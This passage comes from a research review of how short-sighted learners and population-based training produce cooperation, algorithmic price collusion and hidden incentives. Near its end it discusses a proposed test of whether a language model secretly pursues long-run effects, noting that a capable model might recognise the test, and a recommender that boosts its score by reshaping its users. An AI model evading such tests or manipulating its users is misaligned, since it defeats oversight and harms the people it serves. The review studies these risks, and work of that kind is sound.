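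Permanent mutual defection, however, is stable at every γ. Geng and colleagues also simulated learning to see which stable pair it reaches, starting all their Q-learners as defectors. With b = 5, c = 1 and γ = 0.999, the learners moved to win-stay, lose-shift, and cooperation took over in the averages across 100 runs. They could leave defection, even though it is stable, because each update used only 64 interactions, and the resulting noise sometimes pushed the estimates across the boundary. This shows that far-sighted Q-learners can find cooperation on their own. But it is a weak test of the threshold, because the threshold for win-stay, lose-shift is ¼ with these payoffs and the main simulations all use γ = 0.999.

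The study derives similar conditions for other ways cooperation can bring later benefits. In one model, players meet new partners each time and can sometimes see a partner's reputation. Cooperating with partners of good reputation is stable when γ times the chance of seeing the reputation exceeds c/b. That chance takes the place of the degree of reciprocity in γbr − c. In another model, mutual cooperation keeps a shared environment productive, and any defection degrades it for the next round. If cooperating gives the other player 5 in the productive state and 2 in the degraded one, at a cost of 1, a defector saves 1 now and loses 3 next round, so cooperation is stable when γ exceeds ⅓. All of these conditions fail when γ = 0.

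Geng and colleagues also describe a form of cooperation that doesn't depend on future rewards. Two Q-learners without memory play the donation game, starting with the same, sufficiently optimistic estimates. While both cooperate, they rarely try defection, so its estimate rises slowly. When it overtakes the estimate for cooperation, both switch to defecting, get a payoff of 0, and quickly switch back. With b = 2, c = 1 and 1% of moves random, cooperation is the preferred action more than 99% of the time at this balance. The condition for the balance doesn't involve γ, so it also applies to per-step learners. Cooperating always yields c less than defecting, however, and the balance disappears once more than about 29% of moves are random. The calculation also assumes that the two learners' estimates stay identical, which would be hard for real learners with separate experiences to maintain.

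### Language models that compare single rounds

Short-sighted calculation also appears in systems that nobody trained on the donation game. In *SODE*, Jung, Oh and colleagues (2026) had five small language models with publicly available weights play a repeated prisoner's dilemma. Mutual cooperation gives each player 3 points, mutual defection gives each 1, and a player who exploits a cooperator gets 5 while the cooperator gets 0. Three were reasoning models, which write out their working before answering, and two were ordinary instruction-following models. Each model played 50 games of 30 rounds against each of four fixed opponents. Two opponents were generous, and the other two were extortionate, cooperating just often enough to make cooperation with them worthwhile while keeping most of the gains.

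The written reasoning of one model, Qwen3-8B, shows why it often defected. It calculated that if its opponent cooperated with probability p, cooperating would bring 3p and defecting would bring 5p + (1 − p) = 4p + 1. Since 4p + 1 is always larger, it defected. The arithmetic is correct for one round, but it treats p as fixed. The more generous opponent always cooperated after the model cooperated, but did so with a probability between 0.18 and 0.36 after it defected. The model's reasoning left out this effect of its move on the opponent's next move, as the updates of a learner with γ = 0 do.

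Jung and colleagues then added a short reminder that the best choice for a single round may not give the highest total over the game. They measured its effect by subtracting a model's cooperation rate against extortionate opponents from its rate against generous ones. This difference rose from 0.53 to 0.80 for Qwen3-8B but barely changed for Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, an instruction-following model, going from −0.12 to −0.10. The effect looks larger in one of their tables because Qwen's 0.80 appears beside an average of 0.29 for all three reasoning models without the reminder.

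This measure doesn't track far-sighted self-interest very well, because a selfish player with a long horizon would do better to cooperate with both kinds of opponent and would score close to zero on it. Even against the harsher extortionate opponent, the probabilities listed by Jung and colleagues imply that always cooperating would earn about 1.9 a round in the long run, compared with 1 for always defecting. With the reminder, Qwen also kept cooperating at a high rate with the generous opponents throughout the game, which is more telling. Always cooperating with the more generous of the two earns 3 a round, compared with about 2.2 for always defecting, so this change is consistent with a longer horizon.

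The experiment tested the models' reasoning, so it gives little evidence about how they became short-sighted and none that their training ignored later rewards. The original prompt had already told them to maximise their total score over the game, yet Qwen still compared single rounds. The reminder may have led Qwen to consider the whole game, or it may have served as a hint that defecting was the wrong answer. A reminder that mentioned the total score without casting doubt on the short-term choice would help distinguish these explanations. Jung and colleagues tried the reminder on only two models, so the results don't yet show that reasoning models in general would respond as Qwen did.

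## How myopic learners can cooperate without outer selection

A learner can end up cooperating even though its updates give it no credit for the later benefits. It may misjudge the reward for defecting, or it may cooperate by chance for long enough that the behaviour persists. In a large population, it may eventually meet co-players who make cooperation worthwhile. None of these routes requires an outer loop, so cooperation by a supposedly myopic learner does not prove that training has revealed a long-horizon incentive to it.

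### A per-step learner misled by its own habits

Krueger and colleagues found that a Q-learner with γ = 0 mostly cooperated with its past self in 10 of 30 runs. In those runs, its value estimates for cooperating and defecting both stayed near −0.07. In the runs that ended in defection, the estimates were about −0.92 for cooperating and −0.45 for defecting.

These agents couldn't observe their previous action, so each kept only two estimates, the average reward from every time it had cooperated and the average from every time it had defected. An agent chose at random in 10% of steps and otherwise took the action with the higher estimate. It therefore took the lower-rated action 5% of the time.

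If the previous action were equally likely to be cooperation or defection, defecting would average 0 and cooperating −½. But an agent that follows its estimates tends to repeat itself, so nearly all its actions follow a cooperation while it rates cooperation higher, and a defection while it rates defection higher. The table gives the average rewards in each of these two phases, ignoring the first step after a change of phase.

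| | Cooperating | Defecting |
|---|---|---|
| While the agent mostly cooperates | −0.05 | 0.45 |
| While the agent mostly defects | −0.95 | −0.45 |
| Whole run, with 94% of steps in the cooperative phase | −0.05 | −0.05 |

Defecting is better by ½ in both phases, but this advantage disappears over the whole run because almost all cooperation happens in the good phase, while more than half of defection happens in the bad one. An agent that could see its last action would keep separate estimates for the two situations and find defection better in both.

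The balance maintains itself. During a cooperative phase, an occasional defection usually earns ½ and raises the estimate for defecting. Once that estimate exceeds the one for cooperating, the agent defects repeatedly, which soon earns −½ a step and lowers the estimate again. An agent that cooperates in a fraction x of steps earns (x − 1)/2 on average, so estimates of −0.07 imply that it cooperated in about 86% of steps. This fits the 80–90% rates that Krueger and colleagues observed in cooperative runs.

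Steady defection maintains itself too, because an agent in the second row of the table rates defecting higher and has no reason to stop. That explains why cooperation never appeared without the special initialisation. Besides the artificial memory of a bad result from defecting, Krueger and colleagues set each agent's previous action to cooperation. Cooperation persisted when the experiments ran for 50,000 steps instead of 3,000, though nobody has proved that it lasts forever. (Krueger and colleagues suspect that a similar correlation helps population-based training produce cooperation even at T = 1.)

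Cooperation in 10 of 30 runs, from a favourable start, shows that a per-step learner can cooperate without any long-horizon incentive, but it is poor evidence that such learners tend to cooperate.

### Two learners that switch together

Two separate Q-learners can mislead each other in much the same way. *Artificial Intelligence and Spontaneous Collusion* (Banchio and Mantegazza, 2022) analysed pairs of Q-learners that play a prisoner's dilemma without remembering earlier moves. The main simulations used γ = 0.9, but the learners are still myopic because their updates ignore how an action affects the co-player's later moves. A learner without memory has only one state, so the term γ max Q adds the same amount to its target whichever action it took, and raising γ raises the estimates for both actions without favouring either.

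The pairs nevertheless cooperated much of the time, going through the cycle described earlier for two optimistic learners. Banchio and Mantegazza call the mechanism spontaneous coupling. When one learner begins to defect, the other finds that cooperating now earns a low payoff and soon defects as well. While both defect, they seldom try cooperating, so their estimates of its value still reflect the time when the other player cooperated. Both return to cooperating before either has accurately learned how low the payoff is for cooperating with a defector.

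Written for the donation game, their condition for this balance is

ε < 1 − √(c/b),

where ε is the fraction of rounds in which a learner picks its action at random. With b = 2 and c = 1, the limit is 29%, as in the similar model of Geng and colleagues, and again it doesn't depend on γ. If b is nine times c, the limit is 67%, while researchers who study Q-learning in games typically set ε to 10% or less.

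At ε = 0.1 and b = 2c, their formulas give the same 94% as the table for the past-self game. The results match because, if two learners always switch together, a learner's own phase predicts the co-player's move just as the lone agent's phase predicts its previous action.

Here too the proof assumes identical estimates, and even then some starting values lead to permanent defection. In the simulations, the two learners' estimates drifted apart and play became chaotic, but the overall share of cooperation stayed fairly close to the formula's prediction. The proof therefore seems to depend on identical estimates more than the learners' behaviour does.

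### Price-setting with γ = 0

Economists care about these results because many firms now let software set their prices. When two sellers both keep their prices high, they are cooperating with each other at their customers' expense. Banchio and Mantegazza illustrate this with two firms that have no costs and can charge either 0.5 or 2. Total demand is 3 minus the lower price. The cheaper firm gets all the customers, and firms with equal prices split them. Each firm's profit is then:

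| | Rival charges 2 | Rival charges 0.5 |
|---|---|---|
| **Firm charges 2** | 1 | 0 |
| **Firm charges 0.5** | 1.25 | 0.625 |

Each firm does better by charging the lower price, whichever price its rival charges, so this is another prisoner's dilemma. Both firms use Q-learning with γ = 0, and the outcome depends on which estimates they update.

If each firm updates only the estimate for the price it charged, the pair can settle at either price, depending on the starting estimates. The high-price outcome is rather trivial in the simplest version, where the firms never experiment, because a firm that starts out favouring the price of 2 may never try the other price. But Banchio and Mantegazza report that high prices also persist when the firms occasionally pick a price at random.

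Suppose instead that each firm also works out what the price it didn't charge would have earned against the rival's current price, and updates both estimates. While the rival charges 2, the estimate for charging 0.5 rises towards 1.25, so the firm cuts its price. Once both firms have cut their prices, the estimates settle at 0.625 for the low price and 0 for the high one, and neither firm has a reason to raise its price again.

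Asker, Fershtman and Pakes had earlier simulated a larger game with 100 possible prices. Banchio and Mantegazza report that prices in those simulations stayed above the competitive level when firms updated only their estimate for the price they charged, but not when they updated their estimates for every price. They explain the difference by proving that, in any game where each player has one action that is best whatever the others do, their type of learner will learn that action if it updates all its estimates at the same rate and the other players keep trying all their actions.

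### Whether the effect is an artefact

Some researchers don't regard this as real cooperation. *Self-Play Q-learners Can Provably Collude in the Iterated Prisoner's Dilemma* (2023) notes that memoryless Q-learners have no stable point at which cooperation has the strictly higher estimate. They can only balance between the two actions, and the paper describes the resulting partial cooperation as an artefact of the memoryless setting. Calvano and colleagues, whose work on pricing algorithms Banchio and Mantegazza discuss, warn that high prices alone may reflect a mistake by a badly designed algorithm, so they examine the strategies the algorithms learn as well as the prices.

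The critics are right that the learners are making a mistake. They sample the two actions under different conditions, so they don't learn that defecting gives a higher payoff in any given round. Their cooperation can also be fragile. In *Learned Collusion* (2023), two Q-learners in a prisoner's dilemma cooperated with each other only in short phases, broken up by disorganised play, and then fell back into long periods of defection. More experimentation and faster adaptation helped them escape defection, but also made cooperation harder to sustain.

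Customers pay the same high price whether or not the behaviour is an artefact. Banchio and Mantegazza argue that the outcomes look just like those of a cartel whose members punish price cuts but can't observe one another perfectly. An observer who saw only the prices would struggle to tell whether the firms were responding to a long-term incentive.

Telling learners what each action would have earned in a round would help to separate the two explanations. A memoryless learner with this information stops cooperating. A Q-learner with γ = 0.9 that remembers its last move would keep cooperating with tit-for-tat, because correct estimates favour cooperation against that opponent.

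Random fluctuations can also help learners cooperate when they have a long-horizon incentive. Barfuss and Meylahn (2023), in *Intrinsic fluctuations of reinforcement learning promote cooperation*, studied Q-learners that remember the last round and give later rewards a high weight, so their result is not evidence about learners with γ = 0.

### Escape by a lucky run

An older theory from sociology relies more on chance. Flache and Macy (2002) showed that two standard models of human learning both predict "stochastic collusion", in which players' choices vary randomly until they happen to settle into lasting mutual cooperation. Izquierdo, Izquierdo and Gotts (2008), in *Reinforcement Learning Dynamics in Social Dilemmas*, replicated the sociologists' work on one of these, the Bush–Mosteller model, and examined how long players take to reach lasting cooperation.

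A learner in this model has a probability of cooperating and an aspiration level, which is the payoff that counts as good enough. After each round, it becomes more likely to repeat its action if the payoff was above the aspiration level and less likely if the payoff was below it. The update uses only the current payoff and ignores all later rewards. Unlike the per-step learners above, this learner repeats satisfactory actions instead of looking for the best one.

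Izquierdo and colleagues used payoffs of 4 for exploiting a cooperator, 3 for mutual cooperation, 1 for mutual defection and 0 for being exploited, with an aspiration level of 2. Mutual defection gives both players less than 2, so they become more likely to cooperate. When one player exploits the other, the exploiter gets more than 2 for defecting and the victim gets less than 2 for cooperating, so both become less likely to cooperate. These effects balance on average when each player cooperates 37% of the time.

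Mutual cooperation satisfies both players, however, and enough consecutive rounds of it can move them out of that balance. At a learning rate of ½, each round of joint cooperation closes a quarter of the gap between a player's probability of cooperating and 1. Five such rounds in a row raise both players' probabilities from 37% to 85%, and the chance of such a run is about 1 in 190. After that, joint cooperation is likely, and each round of it makes the next more likely. Two players who have reached 90% have about a 44% chance of never defecting again.

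Cooperation takes much longer to develop at low learning rates. At a rate of ½, nearly all the simulated pairs were almost certain to cooperate after 512 rounds. At 1/16, they were still close to the 37% balance after 2,097,152 rounds. At that rate, each round of joint cooperation closes only 1/32 of the gap, so the same climb takes 46 consecutive rounds, with a probability below 1 in 10¹⁷. Izquierdo and colleagues had earlier proved that such pairs eventually reach permanent cooperation with probability 1, but at low learning rates this may take too long to matter.

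The result also depends on the aspiration level. At 0.5, mutual defection is also satisfactory and can become permanent. In simulations where both players began by cooperating 90% of the time, about 70% of runs ended in cooperation and 30% in defection.

Mistakes in carrying out an action make cooperation less stable. Even an error rate of 1 in 1,000 occasionally breaks up runs of joint cooperation, and slower learners take longer to recover. With the aspiration level of 0.5, the simulations suggest that rare mistakes eventually lead to defection almost regardless of where the players start. A single mistaken defection can end cooperation, but the players can leave mutual defection only if both happen to cooperate in the same round.

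### Populations with varied learning rates

Wolfe and Plotkin found that naive learners can also cooperate without faulty estimates or luck in individual rounds. These learners already have a direct incentive to cooperate with co-players who reciprocate enough, and they are myopic only about what others will learn.

In the population of 2,500 learners that ended in near-total defection, every learner had a learning rate of 0.2. Wolfe and Plotkin then gave each learner a fixed rate drawn at random between 0.01 and 0.39, so the average was still 0.2. This population ended up close to generous tit-for-tat, with nearly the highest payoffs possible. No learner copied another, and nothing removed the unsuccessful ones.

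At first, p and q (the probabilities of cooperating after a co-player's cooperation and after a co-player's defection) fall in both populations. Where learning rates vary, the fast learners quickly stop forgiving defections, while the slowest have hardly changed. As defectors become more common, the slow learners gain less by lowering p, because it matters only after a co-player cooperates. They still gain by lowering q, which matters after every defection. In a population where everyone defects 99.9% of the time, a learner's q falls 999 times as fast as its p.

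Slow learners make most of their descent under these later conditions and therefore keep a high p. If a slow learner has p = 0.9, q = 0.8 and a learning rate of 0.01, and everyone else already defects, it takes 160 updates to stop forgiving defections under the payoffs Wolfe and Plotkin used (b = 1, c = ½). Its p falls by less than 0.001 in that time. When all learners have the same rate, they descend together while p is still falling substantially, so fewer of them keep a very high p.

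Both populations then reach a state in which nobody forgives defections and cooperation begins only by mistake. Two reciprocal players who start cooperating will continue for a long time, so each has a lot to gain from being a little more reciprocal. A few strong reciprocators can therefore outweigh many defectors in a reciprocal learner's gradient. If the learner has r = 0.9, one co-player with r = 0.9 carries as much weight as 42 who always defect, but if the learner always defects, that co-player outweighs only one or two of them. On entering this state, the population with equal rates had the higher average p, but the population with varied rates had the higher maximum, which mattered more.

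Wolfe and Plotkin checked this by changing the learning rates at that point. The population that had started with varied rates still reached cooperation when all its members got the same, sufficiently low rate. The other population still ended in defection when its members got varied rates. So variation helps by preserving reciprocal strategies through the early collapse, but it can't bring them back once they are gone.

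In the population with varied rates, the most reciprocal learners led the others to become more cooperative. By update 5,800, everyone had the highest possible p, and the average q had risen to 0.41. Forgiveness levelled off around ½, because above that value the population's degree of reciprocity drops below c/b and defecting becomes advantageous again. At update 25,000, one learner was still exploiting the others' forgiveness. A longer, approximate simulation with a smaller sample of the population suggested that this learner would gradually come to cooperate too.

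Preserving a few strong reciprocators would not help per-step learners, whose gradient points towards defection however reciprocal the others are.

### What is proved about these populations

The proofs cover less than the simulations. Wolfe and Plotkin prove that one condition on the mix of strategies in the unforgiving state guarantees defection and another guarantees tit-for-tat. Suppose some learners have r = 0.9 and the rest always defect. With the simulation's payoffs and error rate, defection is guaranteed if fewer than about 0.7% of learners have r = 0.9, and tit-for-tat is guaranteed if more than about 40% do. Between these values, the theorem doesn't determine the outcome.

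The second condition also assumes that q stays at its minimum throughout, which is unrealistic because the gradient raises q once everyone is reciprocal enough. Neither simulated population met either condition when it first entered the unforgiving state. The population with equal rates met the condition for defection by update 1,900, so it was certain to end in defection. The population with varied rates began forgiving defections again before it met the other condition, so its rise to cooperation is shown only by simulation, not proven.

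Wolfe and Plotkin also prove that when all learners have the highest possible p, generous tit-for-tat is the only state in which no learner has an incentive to change q. Even so, a population may not return to that state after a disturbance. In 500 simulated disturbances of populations of 250, full reciprocity always recovered when learning rates varied within the population and never did when they were equal.

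The simulated result holds reasonably well under other settings. Populations of 1,000 had a sharp boundary between defection and cooperation. Cooperation became more common as b/c rose, and with more variation in learning rates, it could occur at somewhat lower values of b/c. Populations of ten gave mixed outcomes, and for some values of b/c no amount of variation was enough to produce cooperation.

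### Noise in populations and in pairs

A population can also stay diverse without varied learning rates. Wolfe and Plotkin gave all learners the same rate and added a small random change to each strategy update. These populations also came close to generous tit-for-tat, with standard deviations of both 0.01 and 0.05. The random changes presumably keep supplying strongly reciprocal strategies that equal learning rates would otherwise eliminate. This noise differs from the mistakes in the Bush–Mosteller model, which alter single moves and interrupt existing cooperation.

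Noise did little to help learners in isolated pairs cooperate. Of 1,000 pairs with random starting strategies, 98.9% had fallen below 5% cooperation by update 1,240. The other 1.1%, which had all started with a moderate or high cooperation rate, stayed close to full cooperation. A pair has no wider population in which a few strong reciprocators could survive and influence the rest. But the pairs also differed from the population in their noise, which had a standard deviation of only 0.001, and in their learning rate, which was 0.02. A test with the same noise and learning rate in both settings would show more clearly how much the population itself contributes.

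## How selecting among policies rewards long-run results

The learners in Wolfe and Plotkin's populations never copied one another, so the outcome depended on which strategies survived the early collapse. An outer loop that replaces unsuccessful learners with copies of successful ones can favour cooperation more directly, but only if its scores reflect the later benefits of cooperating and it acts before every learner has learned to defect.

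### Population-based training

Jaderberg, Dalibard and colleagues (2017), in *Population Based Training of Neural Networks*, introduced PBT as a way to choose hyperparameters, which are settings such as the learning rate that the training updates themselves leave alone. Researchers often look for good settings by comparing many separate training runs. PBT adjusts the settings while a group of learners is still training, by repeating four steps:

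1. Each learner trains for T steps with its own parameters and hyperparameters.
2. The outer loop scores every learner.
3. Each learner in the bottom 20% discards its parameters and hyperparameters and copies those of a learner picked at random from the top 20%.
4. The outer loop multiplies each copied hyperparameter by 1.2 or 0.8, at random, and training resumes.

In a population of 20, four learners become copies at each outer step and the other 16 carry on as before. Krueger and colleagues used a slightly different version, which perturbs the hyperparameters of all the learners.

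The outer loop can score policies on a different quantity from the one the inner loop maximises. Jaderberg and colleagues trained translation networks by gradient descent but scored them by BLEU, a standard measure of translation quality that gradient descent usually can't optimise directly. Similarly, an inner loop with γ = 0 can maximise immediate reward while the outer loop scores something that depends on earlier actions.

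### Why copying parameters matters

Many outer loops change only hyperparameters, and doing so would not help much in the past-self game. Suppose an agent with γ = 0 cooperates with probability p and updates by REINFORCE after every step. Defecting always earns ½ more than cooperating, so the average update moves the policy parameter towards defection by ηp(1 − p)/2. An agent that starts at p = 0.5 takes about 270 updates to reach 90% defection at a learning rate of 0.1, and about 2,700 at a learning rate of 0.01. Changing only the learning rate could therefore slow the move towards defection but not reverse it.

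Copying parameters can reverse an agent's behavior. In a single outer step, an agent that cooperates 10% of the time can become a copy of one that cooperates 90% of the time. Krueger and colleagues point out that PBT also does this many times within one training run, which gives it more control over the result than most methods that learn how to learn.

Jaderberg and colleagues show how copying helps in a small example. Two learners try to maximise 1.2 − (θ₀² + θ₁²), starting from θ₀ = θ₁ = 0.9. One learner's updates shrink only θ₀ and the other's shrink only θ₁, so each alone reaches a score of about 0.4. If the weaker learner copies the stronger one's values of θ₀ and θ₁ every four updates, the pair comes close to the maximum of 1.2. Most of the gain comes from copying, and slightly changing the direction of the updates adds little.

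The evidence from larger tasks is more mixed. On three-dimensional game levels, Jaderberg and colleagues found that copying network weights alone helped somewhat, but copying weights and tuning hyperparameters together worked best. *Multiple-Frequencies Population-Based Training* (2025) reports that population methods can improve performance significantly even without hyperparameter tuning. In all these cases the updates and the selection push in roughly the same direction, whereas in the past-self game they oppose each other, so selection also has to be strong enough to outweigh the updates.

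### How long the interval has to be

Suppose the outer loop adds up each learner's rewards over T steps. It compares a learner that always cooperates with one that always defects, and both start from the same past move. The cooperator pays c at every step, for a total of cT. Each act of cooperation brings b one step later, but the last act's benefit arrives after the interval has ended, so the cooperator collects only b(T − 1). It comes out ahead when b(T − 1) > cT, or

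T > b/(b − c).

In the past-self game, b = 1 and c = ½, so T has to be greater than 2.

| Interval T | Cost of cooperating | Benefit within the interval | Cooperator's lead |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | ½ | 0 | −½ |
| 2 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| 3 | 1½ | 2 | ½ |
| 10 | 5 | 9 | 4 |
| 100 | 50 | 99 | 49 |

The usual payoffs of b = 2 and c = 1 give the same threshold. If cooperation is barely worthwhile, with b = 1.1 and c = 1, the interval has to be at least 12 steps.

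This threshold is closely related to the one for the discount factor. A learner with discount factor γ behaves as though 1/(1 − γ) steps remained, which equals b/(b − c) at the threshold γ = c/b. An outer loop that sums rewards therefore has to cover about as many steps as a single learner would need to consider.

A sum over T steps still leaves a small incentive to defect. An agent gets the highest total by cooperating until the last step and then defecting, which saves c because the resulting loss falls in the next interval. The agents in the past-self game can't do this because their policy is a single probability that applies at every step. A policy that could track the outer loop's schedule might learn to do it.

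### Scoring only the last step

In the PBT experiment, Krueger and colleagues scored each agent by its reward on the last step of the interval rather than by its summed rewards. That reward depends on the agent's last two actions, which both fall within the interval if T is at least 2. An agent that cooperates with a constant probability p then has an expected score of p/2 − ½, which rises with p. This scoring therefore favors cooperation at T = 2, where summed rewards give a tie, and longer intervals don't increase the advantage.

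A single step is a noisy measure, however. Suppose half the agents cooperate 90% of the time and the other half 10% of the time. The best score, ½, goes to agents that cooperated and then defected, which 9% of each group will have done. The next best score, 0, goes to agents that cooperated twice, which 81% of the first group but only 1% of the second will have done. The top 20% of the population therefore consists mostly of cooperative agents, and the bottom 20% mostly of uncooperative ones. One round of copying raises the cooperative share from 50% to about 61%, if the agents learn little during the interval.

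Selection works less well when most agents have inconsistent policies. With the random starting policies in this experiment, about 21% of agents would cooperate and then defect, which is enough to fill the top 20%. About as many would defect and then cooperate, which earns the lowest score. The two groups have the same average p. Copying begins to favour cooperation only when the agents' policies become more consistent.

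### What happened in the past-self game

Krueger and colleagues ran PBT with populations of 10, 100 and 1,000 agents. PBT tuned only the learning rate, which started at values between 0.01 and 1. Agents without an outer loop almost always learned to defect, whereas those in large populations with short PBT intervals often learned to cooperate, even though the reward function and the inner loop's γ of 0 were unchanged.

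Larger populations made cooperation more common, which Krueger and colleagues attribute to outliers. The distribution of random starting policies supports this explanation. An agent has about a 1.4% chance of starting with p above 0.9, so the chance of having at least one such agent is 13% in a population of 10 and 76% in a population of 100. A population of 1,000 will usually contain about 14 of them. PBT perturbs the hyperparameters but copies the parameters unchanged, so it can only spread cooperative policies that arise from random starts or noise in learning.

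Shorter intervals also produced more cooperation, although the table of summed rewards might lead readers to expect the opposite. Since the score depended on only two actions, a longer interval didn't make selection favor cooperation more strongly, but it gave the inner loop more time to increase defection. At a learning rate of 0.1, about 27 rounds of selection occur while defection rises from 50% to 90% if T = 10, but only two or three if T = 100.

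A second test produced a similar result without a prisoner's dilemma. A simple predictor had to guess two random numbers that both averaged zero, so zero was the best immediate guess for each. But guessing above 0.5 for one of them removed the randomness from the other at the next step. This reduced the later error but added more than 0.25 to the current expected squared error. Ordinary training kept the guesses near zero, while PBT with large populations often produced predictors that guessed above 0.5 despite the immediate loss. This makes it less likely that the result is specific to REINFORCE or to one payoff table.

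### An outer loop that sums rewards

To check whether PBT itself was responsible, Krueger and colleagues replaced it with a second REINFORCE learner. This outer loop adjusted the same policy parameter to maximise total reward over the last T steps, while the inner loop kept maximising immediate reward. They tested T = 1, 10 and 100. Cooperation appeared only when T was greater than 1, and was highest at T = 100. These results fit the predicted threshold of 2 but don't show exactly where the threshold lies. Finding it would take runs at T = 2, 3 and 4.

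Passing the threshold also isn't enough, because the inner loop keeps pushing towards defection. Over an interval, its T updates have a total weight of T/2, while the outer loop's update pushes towards cooperation with a weight of T/2 − 1. Each weight is multiplied by that loop's learning rate. To outweigh the inner loop on average, the outer loop needs a learning rate at least 25% higher at T = 10, but only about 2% higher at T = 100. This may partly explain why the longest interval did best.

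A longer interval helps the REINFORCE outer loop, which counts more steps as a result, but hurts PBT with last-step scoring, which doesn't benefit from the extra steps and has fewer opportunities to select.

### Why PBT works even at T = 1

PBT also produced cooperation when T was 1. This is harder to explain because the outer loop then scores one step at a time, as the inner loop does, and defection earns more on any single step. The REINFORCE outer loop used the same score at T = 1 and did not produce cooperation.

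Krueger and colleagues suggest that PBT exploits a correlation between an agent's policy and its past. An agent with a cooperative policy probably also cooperated at the last step, so it is probably receiving the benefit now. A steady cooperator earns 0 per step and a steady defector earns −½. PBT compares whole agents, each with its own past, so the cooperator ranks higher. REINFORCE instead adjusts the probability of the action just taken. The benefit of earlier cooperation arrives whether the agent now cooperates or defects, so on average that benefit doesn't favour either action.

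The paper illustrates this with five agents that all cooperate until one suddenly switches to defection. There is no inner loop, and at each step PBT replaces the lowest-scoring agent with a copy of the highest-scoring one. The table covers more steps of the example than the paper does.

| Step | Agent 1 | Agent 2 | Agents 3–5 | What PBT does |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Defects, ½ | Cooperates, 0 | Cooperate, 0 | Copies agent 1 over agent 2 |
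| 2 | Defects, −½ | Defects, ½ | Cooperate, 0 | Copies agent 2 over agent 1, changing nothing |
| 3 | Defects, −½ | Defects, −½ | Cooperate, 0 | Copies a cooperator over agent 1 |
| 4 | Cooperates, −1 | Defects, −½ | Cooperate, 0 | Copies a cooperator over agent 1, changing nothing |
| 5 | Cooperates, 0 | Defects, −½ | Cooperate, 0 | Copies a cooperator over agent 2 |

Cooperation is more stable in this example than Krueger and colleagues claim. They stop at step 2 and conclude that the cycle repeats, which would leave defection confined to a couple of agents. Under their reward table the cycle doesn't repeat, because both defectors earn −½ at step 3, and after step 5 all five agents have cooperative policies again.

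Cooperation is also harder to start at T = 1. If everyone defects and one agent switches to cooperation, that agent earns −1 and PBT replaces it immediately. Only an agent that already cooperated at the previous step earns 0 and gets copied. Once there is one such agent, cooperation spreads, because each new copy either survives its first bad score or is overwritten by another cooperator. At T = 2, an agent that has just switched can spread too, because it receives its first benefit before the outer loop scores it. Cooperation at T = 1 therefore depends more on the starting population, at least among agents that don't learn in between.

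The two control experiments give the hypothesis some support. The REINFORCE outer loop optimizes over a longer horizon without comparing agents, and the Q-learner with γ = 0 exploits correlation without any outer loop. Each sometimes produced cooperation, so either mechanism can be enough, but the experiments don't show how much each contributes to PBT. A more direct test would be to replace every agent's previous action with a random one just before the scored step. If the hypothesis is right, cooperation at T = 1 should then disappear. Moving agents between copies of the game also breaks the link between an agent's previous action and its current reward, and Krueger and colleagues found that this greatly reduced cooperation.

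The T = 1 result means a designer can't always tell from the settings how long Carlsmith's incentivized episode is. Both loops here nominally optimize over one step, yet together they favour policies that do well over many steps.

### A simulated news recommender

Krueger and colleagues also tested PBT in a simulation closer to their motivating example, the recommender that can raise its score by changing its audience. The simulation has ten types of user and ten types of article. At each step a user arrives, and a small neural network predicts which article the user will click and puts one at the top of the page. Users of that type then become more or less likely to return, depending on their interest in the top article, and they become more interested in articles of its type. Both changes happen whatever algorithm is in use, so the experiment tests only whether PBT makes them larger.

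The population had 20 recommenders, with T = 10 and accuracy as the score. PBT copied network weights but did not tune hyperparameters. Each recommender had its own copy of the user population, so it kept the benefit of any change it caused. Krueger and colleagues ran 20 trials with PBT and 20 without, using matching random seeds.

The recommenders trained with PBT became accurate sooner. Their users' interests also changed faster and further, and the mix of users changed faster. The user base typically shrank to a single type after a few hundred steps. These results held for other settings as long as the user types started out about equally common and the mix of users changed faster than their interests did.

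A more accurate recommender might change its users more just because it shows them what they like, so Krueger and colleagues compared the change in users at equal levels of accuracy. PBT was associated with less change than ordinary training when accuracy was below 60%, and with more change when it was above 60%. They suggest that only fairly strong recommenders can pick up the incentive that PBT reveals.

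Timing could also explain the result. The comparison averages over all steps of the runs, and users keep changing throughout. Recommenders trained with PBT reach low accuracy early, when their users have had little time to change. They also reach high accuracy early and then stay there while the changes accumulate. Comparing recommenders at the same accuracy and the same step would help separate the effect of timing from that of a revealed incentive. Without that comparison, the recommender is weaker evidence than the past-self game, where cooperation has no similar alternative explanation.

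### From toy games to larger systems

The runs of the past-self game differ only in the outer loop, so they show that selection can produce behaviour that the inner loop's updates consistently push against. They don't show how often this happens in practice, where a cooperative policy may depend on thousands of parameters and almost never arise by chance.

The usual settings for PBT also look less favourable to the effect. Jaderberg and colleagues used populations of 10 to 80 for reinforcement learning, with 1 to 10 million steps of play between outer steps. For translation, they used 32 networks and an interval of 2,000 updates. They chose intervals long enough for substantial learning by gradient descent. In the past-self game at a learning rate of 0.1, 2,000 updates would take an agent from 50% to about 99% defection before any selection. An inner loop that opposed the long-run incentive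 less strongly would leave more cooperation for selection to act on. *Multiple-Frequencies Population-Based Training* notes that several extensions of PBT use a fixed interval without discussing how to choose it, so designers may be overlooking an important influence on their learners' incentives.

An outer loop can be short-sighted too. *Faster Improvement Rate Population Based Training* (2021) describes PBT's selection as greedy, because it favours whatever scores well now and can lead to worse performance later in training. In a game like Harvest, a policy that picks every apple it can might score best at the first few outer steps. Its copies could replace every restrained harvester before the apples ran out, and PBT would then have no better policy left to copy.

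The past-self results come from one group of researchers, Krueger, Maharaj and colleagues, who had presented an early version of the test in a workshop paper, *Misleading meta-objectives and hidden incentives for distributional shift*. *Testing for consequence-blindness in LLMs using the HI-ADS unit test*, a later post from the same group, proposes running the past-self game on large language models but reports no results. One option is to describe the game in a prompt. Cooperation would then be hard to interpret, since it might depend on the wording, or the model might be imitating far-sighted people in its training text. The other option is to fine-tune the model on the game with γ = 0. According to the post, cooperation after such training would be fairly strong evidence that the model is malign, but a capable model might recognise the test, perhaps because it had read the original paper.

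That conclusion seems too strong without a control. The past-self game tests a learning algorithm, and some algorithms with γ = 0 produce cooperation in agents too simple to be malign. An experimenter would first have to run the same fine-tuning on a small, untrained network. If that network also learned to cooperate, the cause would more likely be the algorithm than anything the language model had learned before fine-tuning.

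## How selection changes the rewards a learner sees

In the past-self game, the agent that cooperates also receives the benefit, so an outer loop that scores agents over enough steps will favour cooperation. In most social dilemmas the benefit goes to someone else, so an outer loop that scores each learner on its own payoff may favour defectors no matter how many steps it includes.

### Who receives the benefit

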